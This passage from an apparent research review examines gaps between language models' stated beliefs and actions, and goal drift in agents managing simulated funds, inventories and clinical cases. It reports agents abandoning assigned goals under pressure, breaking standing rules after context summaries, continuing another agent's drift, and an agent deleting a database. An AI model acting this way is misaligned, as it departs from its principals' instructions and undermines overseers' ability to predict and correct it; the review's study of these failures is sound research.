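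In an invented example, a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having an illness, and diagnoses it in 40 of them. Sixty of the 200 are ill. If the model is acting only on the 30%, it can't tell the patients apart, so it should diagnose about a fifth of each group, or 12 of the 60 ill patients and 28 of the 140 healthy ones. If it instead diagnoses 30 ill patients and 10 healthy ones, which is half of the ill and only 7% of the healthy, it must have had information that it left out of the 30%. The same reasoning would apply if the 30% were inaccurate, for example if 90 of the 200 were ill.

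The second condition is that a higher stated probability should move the model towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. Let *q*(yes, *p*) be the share of patients with stated probability *p* whom the model diagnoses, and *q*(no, *p*) the share in whom it rules the illness out. Then, for any two stated probabilities with *p* < *p*′,

*q*(yes, *p*) / *q*(no, *p*) ≤ *q*(yes, *p*′) / *q*(no, *p*′)

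A model that acts on its stated probabilities should not diagnose an illness less readily when it states a higher probability. It would violate this condition if it diagnosed 30 patients and cleared 60 when it stated a 20% chance of illness, but diagnosed 20 and cleared 80 when it stated 60%. The ratio of diagnosed to cleared patients would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. A doctor who dreads missing the illness might diagnose it at 20%, but she would have no reason to diagnose it less readily at 60%.

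Yamin and colleagues first applied this condition to every pair of actions, including pairs with deferral. In a later version of the paper, they loosened it for cases with three or more actions. In those cases the actions draw on the same patients, so the ratio between two of them can fall even when the choices are rational.

### Small gaps in the strongest models

Two of the four medical tasks used real patient data, on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models built by a pediatrics expert, one for fever and one for crying. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of each failure, Yamin and colleagues predicted each action from the stated probability, then added the true diagnosis and recorded how far the prediction error fell. The table shows that fall as a percentage. Zero would mean that the stated probability already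 contained all the information about the diagnosis that the action reflected.

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Crying | 11.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 4.7 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 left less out of its stated probabilities on every task when it reasoned at length. Individual figures need some caution, because the table shows almost no gap for Llama on crying, yet that result was the worst of all 16 on a second statistical measure.

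Some of the missing information may be about the model's preferences rather than its beliefs. For example, a model might be more willing to diagnose frail patients at any given probability. When the predictor also had the patient's details, adding the true diagnosis usually improved predictions less, but the difference was still statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

Models did better on the second condition. In the choice between diagnosing and ruling out, only Llama violated it, and only on diabetes. DeepSeek-R1 violated it in up to 30% of comparisons involving deferral, but the looser condition might allow some of those. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations.

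Models may have failed the first condition because they reported their beliefs inconsistently, rather than because they ignored them. When a model answered the same question about the same patient several times, its stated probability varied. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points. Suppose a model always acts on a probability of 40%, but reports 30% in one conversation and 50% in another. Its actions would then carry information that its reports lack, so it would fail the test despite acting on its belief.

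### One belief behind many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for this kind of noise by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. (Wilder co-wrote both studies.) Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked models about each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

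For highly capable models, predictions based on that one number ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

Some of the prompts also changed the stakes, which makes the study useful for testing digitization. If missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above one third. Other prompts stated the one-third threshold directly or offered a bet at equivalent odds. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's tendency to act depends on how far its belief *z* is above the threshold *τ*:

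logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Here logit means the logarithm of the odds, and *α* and *β* stay the same across the three kinds of prompt. The researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of prompt and used it to predict choices on the third. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models, even in an area not used in the fitting.

This is good evidence that capable models can act on something like a probability. A model that treated the likelier possibility as certain would act whenever its belief was above 50%, regardless of the threshold, and the formula would predict its choices poorly. But the prompts specified what was uncertain, limited it to two possibilities and often included instructions for weighing them. This makes the task much closer to the burglar calculation than to a credential mismatch with no obvious explanation.

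### Correct sums and the wrong button

Larger gaps appear when a model has to act repeatedly and learn from the results. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons whose average payoffs are unknown. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each button by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

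Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its written calculation pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

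The model's main problem was that it rarely pressed new buttons, even after working out that it should. In games with ten buttons, it had tried an average of only 6.5 after 50 presses. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could act sensibly on what it had learned about buttons it had pressed.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, instead tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the history, even when that button gave poor rewards. A program trained to continue text might well do this without needing a story or a probability.

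Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, reinforcing whatever led to higher payoffs. After training, both models fell less far short of the best possible play. The smallest model explored 12% more of the buttons, and when the history contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share it explored from 50% to 70%. These results show that training can increase exploration, but they give only indirect evidence that it makes a model act on its own calculations, because the researchers did not train the largest model, in which they had measured the gap between calculation and action.

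### What a model could earn from its own beliefs

In a game, researchers can measure the gap between a player's stated probabilities and her actions in points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that move A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 3 points if the opponent plays A and 5 if the opponent plays B. A player who thinks the opponent plays A 70% of the time should expect 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points from A and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 from B. If she plays B, she gives up 1.2 points a round by her own estimate.

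Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made this comparison for three open models playing repeated games against an opponent with fixed habits. They obtained each model's belief about the opponent both by asking the model and by training a probe, a simple predictor that estimated the opponent's habits from the network's internal activity. They then calculated what the model would have earned by always choosing the best move for that belief.

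Acting on the belief found by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, and a model that chose the right move 99 times in 100 would still usually fall slightly short, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play. Acting on its internal belief would have covered 96% of the remaining distance.

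The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have found information that the network contains but doesn't use as a belief. This can't be the whole explanation, because acting on the probabilities the models stated would also have produced better results than their actual play. The internal beliefs also had some effect on play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity towards a different belief about the opponent, its play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance.

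At least part of the shortfall came from the labels on the moves. Models often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. They favored the letter A even when it was no longer listed first. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the calculation. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

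Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, found an even more direct contradiction when models were limited to one-letter replies. The models read the history of a game in which a scorekeeper had started reporting the opposite of every result, along with one verified result that exposed the lie. One prompt asked whether the scorekeeper was lying. Another asked which of two new options paid, when the only information about them came from the same scorekeeper. Two Qwen models picked the right option in only 12 to 20% of the cases where they correctly said the scorekeeper was lying. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 37 to 44% of such cases.

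The models may have recognized the lying less reliably than their diagnoses suggest. The larger Qwen model called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, so some of its correct accusations could have come from a general tendency to accuse. The second prompt did not ask about honesty or include the model's answer to the first, so the model may not have worked out that the scorekeeper was lying when it made its choice. The same difficulty affects any test that asks for beliefs and actions in separate conversations, including the medical one. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so two conversations with the same model may involve different beliefs.

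### Noticing trouble and responding badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a longer task. An agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks, during which demand may shift, a supplier may fail, freight prices may jump, a port may become congested, batches may be faulty or a canal may close. The agent sees only noisy signs of these problems, and each week it has to write down what it thinks is happening before it places an order.

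High costs could mean that the agent misread the signs or that it read them correctly and responded badly. To separate the two, Deb and Krishnan built a reference player that sees exactly the same signs. It updates the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest order. They also used a simple rule that ignores the signs and tops up the stock to a fixed level every week. An agent's score is

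skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

An agent that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the reference player scores 1. In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. The table shows results over 50 episodes for each model.

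| Model | Problems detected | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week they began, yet Grok and DeepSeek had higher costs than a rule that detected none. Deb and Krishnan point out that the last column is a poor measure of the gap. In troubled weeks, every model had fewer shortages when it missed the problem than when it detected it, because serious problems are easier to detect and harder to fix. An agent can also avoid shortages by spending far too much.

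The models ordered both too little and too much. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port but ordered nothing, writing that it had "a very large pipeline" of 104 units in transit. Its shelves were empty, and the congestion was delaying those units. In another, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure, which turned out to last two weeks. It locked in its freight rates for four weeks, flew units in and ordered 80 more, although 117 were already on the way and it was selling only about 20 a week.

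These may not be failures to act on a belief. An agent only had to name a problem to be counted as detecting it, without saying how likely it was or how long it would last. The reference player knew the true rates at which problems start and end, while the models had only a general description. Claude seems to have diagnosed the problem correctly but forecast it badly, which in Conviction Narrative Theory is a correct explanation followed by a wrong simulation. Someone trying to calculate expected costs could make the same mistake.

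### Why a gap is not yet a narrative

Greed, meaning pressing the best button found so far, is the most convincing explanation of the bandit results, because most of the problem disappeared once the model had tried every button. Saying that the model clung to a story about a lucky button would add nothing to this explanation. Greed explains much less in *STOCKTAKE*, where the models often spent too much on problems that were real.

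Models can also describe the right distribution but fail to act on it because they have difficulty choosing at random, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The researchers told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will attack the server it inspects least. Against a perfectly random guard, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of its runs and server D in 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

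Gu and colleagues suggest that this might be one cause of the knowing-doing gap. It probably matters most against opponents who adapt. It does not explain the bandit result, because UCB normally selects one button. It also does not explain the losses in Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games, where the best reply to an opponent with fixed habits is normally a single move.

Inaccurate reports are a more plausible explanation for the medical results, where the gaps were small and the stated probabilities noisy. Models can also be wrong about their own tendencies. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities a model gave for making certain choices differed from those implied by its actual choices. The researchers suggest that the model may be unable to put the strength of its preferences into numbers, as people often are. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that a model's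 internal activity reflected the game more accurately than its words did in four out of five comparisons. But inaccurate reports can't explain the bandit gap, because the model wrote down which button to press and then pressed another.

Choosing by narrative could also produce a gap between the probabilities a model states and how it acts. A model might settle on one explanation and act on it, yet still give a sensible probability for the alternatives if asked in another conversation. People in the digitization experiments did something similar when they gave the less likely explanation a 34% chance and then ignored it.

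A model can digitize and still meet both conditions that Yamin and colleagues tested. Suppose it reports its beliefs accurately, diagnoses every patient it puts above 50% and clears everyone else. Its action depends only on the stated probability, so it meets the first condition. It never becomes less likely to diagnose as that probability rises, so it meets the second. Its decisions would match those of a rational agent who considers a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad. A model that weighed every possibility but reported its beliefs unreliably, however, would fail the first condition. And if a story determined the probability a model stated, but the model then acted correctly on that probability, there would be no gap between the two.

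A belief-action gap is therefore evidence that a model chooses by narrative only if the action follows a particular story more closely than it follows the model's own probability estimates. DeepSeek may have done this after the canal closure, when it bought protection as if the closure were certain to last. But it may instead have overestimated how long closures usually last, or put a very high value on never running out of stock. Its weekly notes don't show which explanation is right, because Deb and Krishnan asked it what was happening and not how likely the closure was to continue.

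## How an adopted story affects an agent's goals

Many decisions have to last. An investor who keeps changing her mind will lose her gains to transaction costs, but if she never changes it, she may hold a failing company to the end. According to Johnson and colleagues, emotion lets people act when there are good arguments on both sides and keeps them committed when they have doubts.

Conviction Narrative Theory distinguishes two states of mind in which people hold a narrative. In an integrated state, a person treats her narrative as provisionally true but stays curious about evidence against it, and changes course if enough builds up. In a divided state, she feels no doubt because she ignores anything that conflicts with the narrative. Tuckett and Nikolic suppose that the conflicting information is still in her mind but she cannot reflect on it.

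These states are hard to tell apart from the outside. The fund manager Tristan Cooper at first held on to his construction shares, partly because he thought he "was smarter than everyone else", but sold them after a second accounting irregularity. Because the shares recovered, Tuckett and Nikolic treat the sale as a failure to maintain a correct thesis. If the company had collapsed, the same sale would look like a sensible response to evidence. Tuckett and others have also looked for divided states in news archives. In coverage of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, excited words increasingly outweighed anxious ones before the financial crisis, even after signs of trouble in the housing market. This pattern might be a sign of a divided state across a whole market, but the researchers chose the case knowing how it had ended.

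The theory suggests that an agent with a settled story about what it is doing should treat setbacks and distractions as part of that story and keep to its goal. But if the story changes, the goal may change too. A trading agent told to maximise profit might start buying green shares once it sees itself as leading a shift towards sustainability, even though nobody has changed its instructions. An agent that calculates expected utility from a fixed goal would change its actions when its beliefs change, but not its goal.

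### What an agent reads about itself

Before each new step, an agent reads a record of its earlier actions and notes. From it, the agent can infer the state of its task and also what kind of agent has been doing the task. Thirty purchases of green shares are good evidence of what comes next in the text and, according to the persona selection model, of which character the network is playing, but they are no evidence that green shares will grow faster.

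Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the surrounding software often replaces the older parts with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects standing rules, such as one against emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while they could see the full history, but they did so in 30% of runs after the history was summarised once. Chen checked 81 of the runs with summaries more closely and found no violations in the 18 where the summary had kept the rule, but violations in 40% of the other 63.

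The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. These agents had lost a rule, which is different from adopting a new goal, and an agent that carefully weighed probabilities would also ignore a rule it could no longer see. DeepSeek's results hint at something more than a lost rule, because it broke rules more often after summarising (59%) than when it had never had a rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden request look like normal work. But with 27 runs in each condition the difference could easily be chance, and across all seven models rule-breaking was less common after summarising than when there had never been a rule.

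An early interpretation can also persist through shared notes. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models play medical specialists who saw the same child in turn and wrote in a shared record. The child had developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection. Early notes strongly influenced later specialists even when new evidence contradicted the notes, an effect the researchers call "narrative lock-in". Hiding those notes reduced the effect, and pointing out contradictions was the most reliable way to change an agent's mind. These results are suggestive, but they come from one invented case, and the researchers don't report how much hiding the notes reduced the effect. A real doctor would also give some weight to a colleague's opinion.

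### A fund manager under pressure

The most direct experiments on goals use a simulated investment fund. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a model the fund's manager and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter the model received a budget and traded shares. Every share suited either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the researchers could track the model's goal through its trades without relying on what it said.

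The researchers tried to move the agent off its goal in two ways. First, they put pressure on it with news of rivals doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders, distracting technical questions and, once it had started to drift, articles praising its new direction. None of these messages told it to change its goal. Second, they gave it a temporary goal. For example, the agent might have to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then notice that it had reached that amount and return to cutting emissions.

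To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or temporary goal. If *φ*ᵦ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right shares in the baseline run, and *φ*ₑ is the share in the test run, then

drift through action = *φ*ᵦ − *φ*ₑ

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how many of the wrong shares the agent still held at the end, again compared with the baseline.

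All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was cutting emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Some of this drift may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a manager told to maximise profit has not been told to ignore the climate. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions called the goal the "one and only" goal and told the agent to ignore the other.

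Even with these stronger instructions, a temporary goal caused more drift, especially when it lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always put new money into the right shares, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The goals the agents stated therefore changed along with their trades, although an agent could simply have inferred its answer from its past purchases.

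Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. To test whether the instructions were too far back in the text, they replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length explains little of it. To test whether the agent was copying its own earlier actions, they kept the incoming messages but replaced everything it had done with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings, and tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most before.

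The second test is weaker than it looks because an agent that copied the random strings would stop trading and score maximum drift without adopting another goal. Most of the correlations between models were also not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive", but later name copying as the main mechanism. In a third test, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than when it continued its own, and Sonnet drifted a little when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

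### Taking over another agent's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) focused on the third test. Models from 2025 managed the same fund, with instructions to maximise profit and pressure to make it greener, and they hardly drifted over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and generally bought even more of the wrong shares. With extended reasoning, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. They usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the fund back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

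GPT-5.1 was also the only model to recover every time when the inherited record included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old green shares, although their instructions were to use existing holdings too. Qwen did the same in a run where it had made all the earlier trades itself. It wrote that it was in the profit phase and that two green holdings were "prime candidates for sale", but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

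Models that followed their instructions more strictly were not consistently better at resisting an inherited record. Qwen was among the worst at resisting one, yet when a user's instruction openly contradicted the original goal, it kept to that goal more often than any model outside the GPT family. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly every model recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each condition only five or ten times, and the inherited pressure record in the fund came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so another record might have given different results.

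### A story to continue or a pattern to copy

An inherited record could work as a story. After taking over, Qwen wrote about "our commitment to sustainability" and the fund's growing reputation, as if it had joined a company with a history and a purpose. Its text gave a reason for the purchases, described where they were leading and presented them as good, which covers most of what Johnson and colleagues require of a narrative. But the record contained 30 examples of buying green shares, each with a paragraph of similar prose, so a model that only copied would produce both the purchases and the talk of commitment.

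Models copy their earlier mistakes even in a task with hardly any story to follow and nothing good or bad in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw in its own history, the more it made at turn 100. Saying that the model inferred it was playing someone bad at sums adds little to saying that it copied the errors.

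When models reasoned before answering, their past mistakes no longer affected them. In the investment fund, reasoning helped but did not always solve the problem. Something besides copying may therefore be involved, though it need not be an adopted story. Selling off a portfolio takes more steps than adding a number, so a model may know what to do but do it badly.

Another of Menon and colleagues' tests gives the clearest sign of an agent reinterpreting its record. After a model had maximised profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to say that its goal was to cut emissions. Qwen and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. With extended reasoning, Sonnet usually switched to the new goal. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission shares. The trades were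 the same, but it now saw them as a mistake. This rules out pure copying of past behaviour, though an agent that simply checked its instructions could also have switched.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the inherited trades the same and changing only the reason given for them. One version of the record could describe the green purchases as the fund's new purpose, and another could describe them as a misunderstanding by the previous manager. Both versions would include the same clear instruction to maximise profit. A model that copies actions would keep buying green shares in both versions, a model that follows the story would do so only in the first, and a model that works from its stated goal would stop in both.

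### Holding on to a first diagnosis

Agents also seem to stick with an explanation after adopting it. In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model settled on infection as the explanation and kept it through three rounds of new data, never identifying the relapsed blood disorder that was the main problem. *RealICU* (2026) reports that agents working with intensive-care records commit too early to an interpretation and ignore later evidence. This looks like a divided state, but an agent may keep its interpretation for other reasons, such as not understanding the new evidence.

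For *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the results, then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. In organisms where an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result favoured the true fault instead, but after 14 more experiments the agent named G008 as the fault.

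Follow-up tests suggest that stubbornness was not the main problem. Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models a working hypothesis, a rival hypothesis, the predictions of each, and a result that distinguished between them. Six of the seven kept or dropped the working hypothesis correctly almost every time. They sometimes dropped a hypothesis even when the result was inconclusive. The researchers then showed all seven models the full record of a real session, with varying amounts of help.

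| What the models received | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full record, two possible faults and what each predicted | 88–100% |
| Full record and the two possible faults | 51–74% |
| Full record only | 37–77% |

The models did much worse when they had to work out for themselves what each fault would cause. In Conviction Narrative Theory's terms, they had trouble with simulation, much like the stock-managing agents that identified a blocked port and then misjudged its effects. This does not fully rule out that the models also cling to a story they have adopted, because nearly all the records came from Opus 4.6 and the researchers had supplied the hypotheses, so most models were not defending their own work. In their own sessions on the same organisms, the models were right only 9 to 58% of the time. This may be because Opus ran better experiments, or because models find it harder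 to give up a conclusion they reached themselves.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It looked at cases where a model had given a wrong diagnosis before it had enough evidence. When models were given the rest of the evidence, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 to 78% of these cases, so many of the errors came from stopping too soon. But the researchers had removed the original diagnosis from the text, which means the study didn't test whether models would stick to it.

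Some designers try to build something like an integrated state into the agent's working record. The system in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) keeps a list of competing causes and looks for evidence that would separate them, so that it does not anchor on a plausible first diagnosis. It still changes its main diagnosis only when cited evidence and a separate check support the change.

### Staying with a failing plan

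People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, especially if they made the first decision themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports a classic test of this on OpenAI's o4-mini. Playing a financial executive, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between them. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $4.65 million after poor results and $14.41 million after good ones. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the first choice itself than when a predecessor had, which is the opposite of what people do.

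The result changed when the prompt gave the model the life story of a vice-president who had championed one division for over two decades. The division was in decline, and his stock options depended on it. He was also getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

The story changed the payoffs, so this result could reflect either the narrative or a calculation of self-interest. A vice-president with his savings in one division has a selfish reason to fund it, even if the company would do better funding the other. The prompt also told the model that the decision would shape its own future and legacy. No version included the long career without the stock options, so the experiment cannot show which part of the story mattered. Barkett and colleagues also report that two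 agents deciding as equals escalated in 99% of runs, but some of the averages they give for that experiment contradict each other, so the result is hard to interpret.

Agents can get stuck even when they have no biography. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

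### When an agent should persist

In an expected-utility calculation, an agent's goals determine the value of each outcome and its beliefs determine the probabilities. If a profit-seeking agent buys shares in a wind-turbine maker because it expects oil companies to face heavy fines, it has kept its goal. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o mini noted that an oil company had the highest forecast growth but bought into a wind-turbine maker anyway, citing criticism of the oil company and the need for a more sustainable focus. It had been told that the forecasts were accurate, so a changed belief about growth probably doesn't explain the purchase. It may have adopted a new goal, or it may have concluded from the stakeholders' emails that the fund's owners now wanted something different, and the drift score is the same in either case.

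Persisting with a plan can be rational. For example, with invented numbers, a company has spent 60 on a project, must spend another 40 to finish it, and will earn 70 if it works. If *p* is the chance that it works, finishing has an expected value of 70*p* − 40, so it is better than stopping when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The 60 is left out because it is gone either way. If stopping would itself cost 5 in cancelled contracts, finishing is better when 70*p* − 40 is above −5, or *p* is above 0.5. An agent that continues at 0.53 may therefore be persisting because of a story or because it has counted the cost of stopping.

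An agent should usually keep its goal until someone with the authority to change it does so, but it should give up its beliefs about how to reach that goal as soon as the evidence is against them. The PocketOS agent seems to have failed to do the second. By its own account, it was still pursuing its task when it guessed wrongly about what deletion would do, so holding more firmly to its goal would not have saved the database.

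Agents should perhaps abandon some goals. In the emergency-room simulation, critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step they waited, and an agent got a perfect score by putting insured patients first regardless of this risk. Reports of those deaths counted as adversarial pressure. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct, and that models' difficulty keeping a goal over long tasks currently limits how well they could pursue a harmful one.

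## What an overseer can predict

To step in before an agent makes a mistake, an overseer needs to predict what it will do. This is harder than explaining a choice afterward, when some story or set of odds will usually fit. Predictability here means how accurately the overseer can predict choices she has not yet seen, including choices in scenarios unlike those she has studied. These unfamiliar scenarios matter most because a company usually tests an agent in one set of situations and uses it in others.

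An overseer could predict an agent's choices from the reasons it gives, from its stated probabilities and an estimate of how bad it considers each mistake, or from a statistical model of its past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI predicted people's decisions more accurately from their earlier decisions than from their accounts of what they wanted. As few as two earlier decisions could be as useful as a person's account.

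### Reasons and fitted rules

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, by Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni, makes a similar comparison for language models. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients would keep taking it. Neither option was better on everything. From each model's choices on 400 problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave each attribute, using the formula

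logit Pr(A) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute *i*, *β*ᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and *β*₀ allows for a general preference for the option labeled A. As an invented example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety 1.5, and A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. If nothing else differs, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives A a 27% chance. The formula therefore predicts B, mainly because B is safer.

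On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The models also had to name the attribute that had mattered most, and their answer matched the formula's in only 61.0% of cases. Some of these mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42% in those cases, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

Freedman and Toni tested whether the formula or the model's stated reason was more accurate by deleting one attribute from the prompt in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Deleting the attribute the formula had picked changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So the stated reasons had some bearing on the choice, but the formula was more often right about what had driven it.

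The new problems combined the same four attributes in new ways, so the 80% figure measures prediction on problems similar to the earlier ones. It may also be close to the highest accuracy possible on such problems, because two runs of the same problem, often with the options swapped or the attributes reordered, produced the same choice only 73% of the time.

### The costs a model acts on

A formula like this does not separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate them using the four medical tasks from their earlier work on stated probabilities. They used each model's decisions to infer its penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring.

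In an invented example, a model rules an illness out when it puts the probability below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50%, and defers in between. Ruling out and deferring must seem equally bad to the model at 12.5%, so it treats a missed illness as eight times as bad as deferring. By the same reasoning, the 50% threshold implies that it treats a false alarm as twice as bad as deferring. The model therefore acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't follow such exact thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model usually takes the action with the lowest expected loss, and looked for the losses that made its decisions most probable.

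They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probability of illness, predicted the model's action.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
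| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

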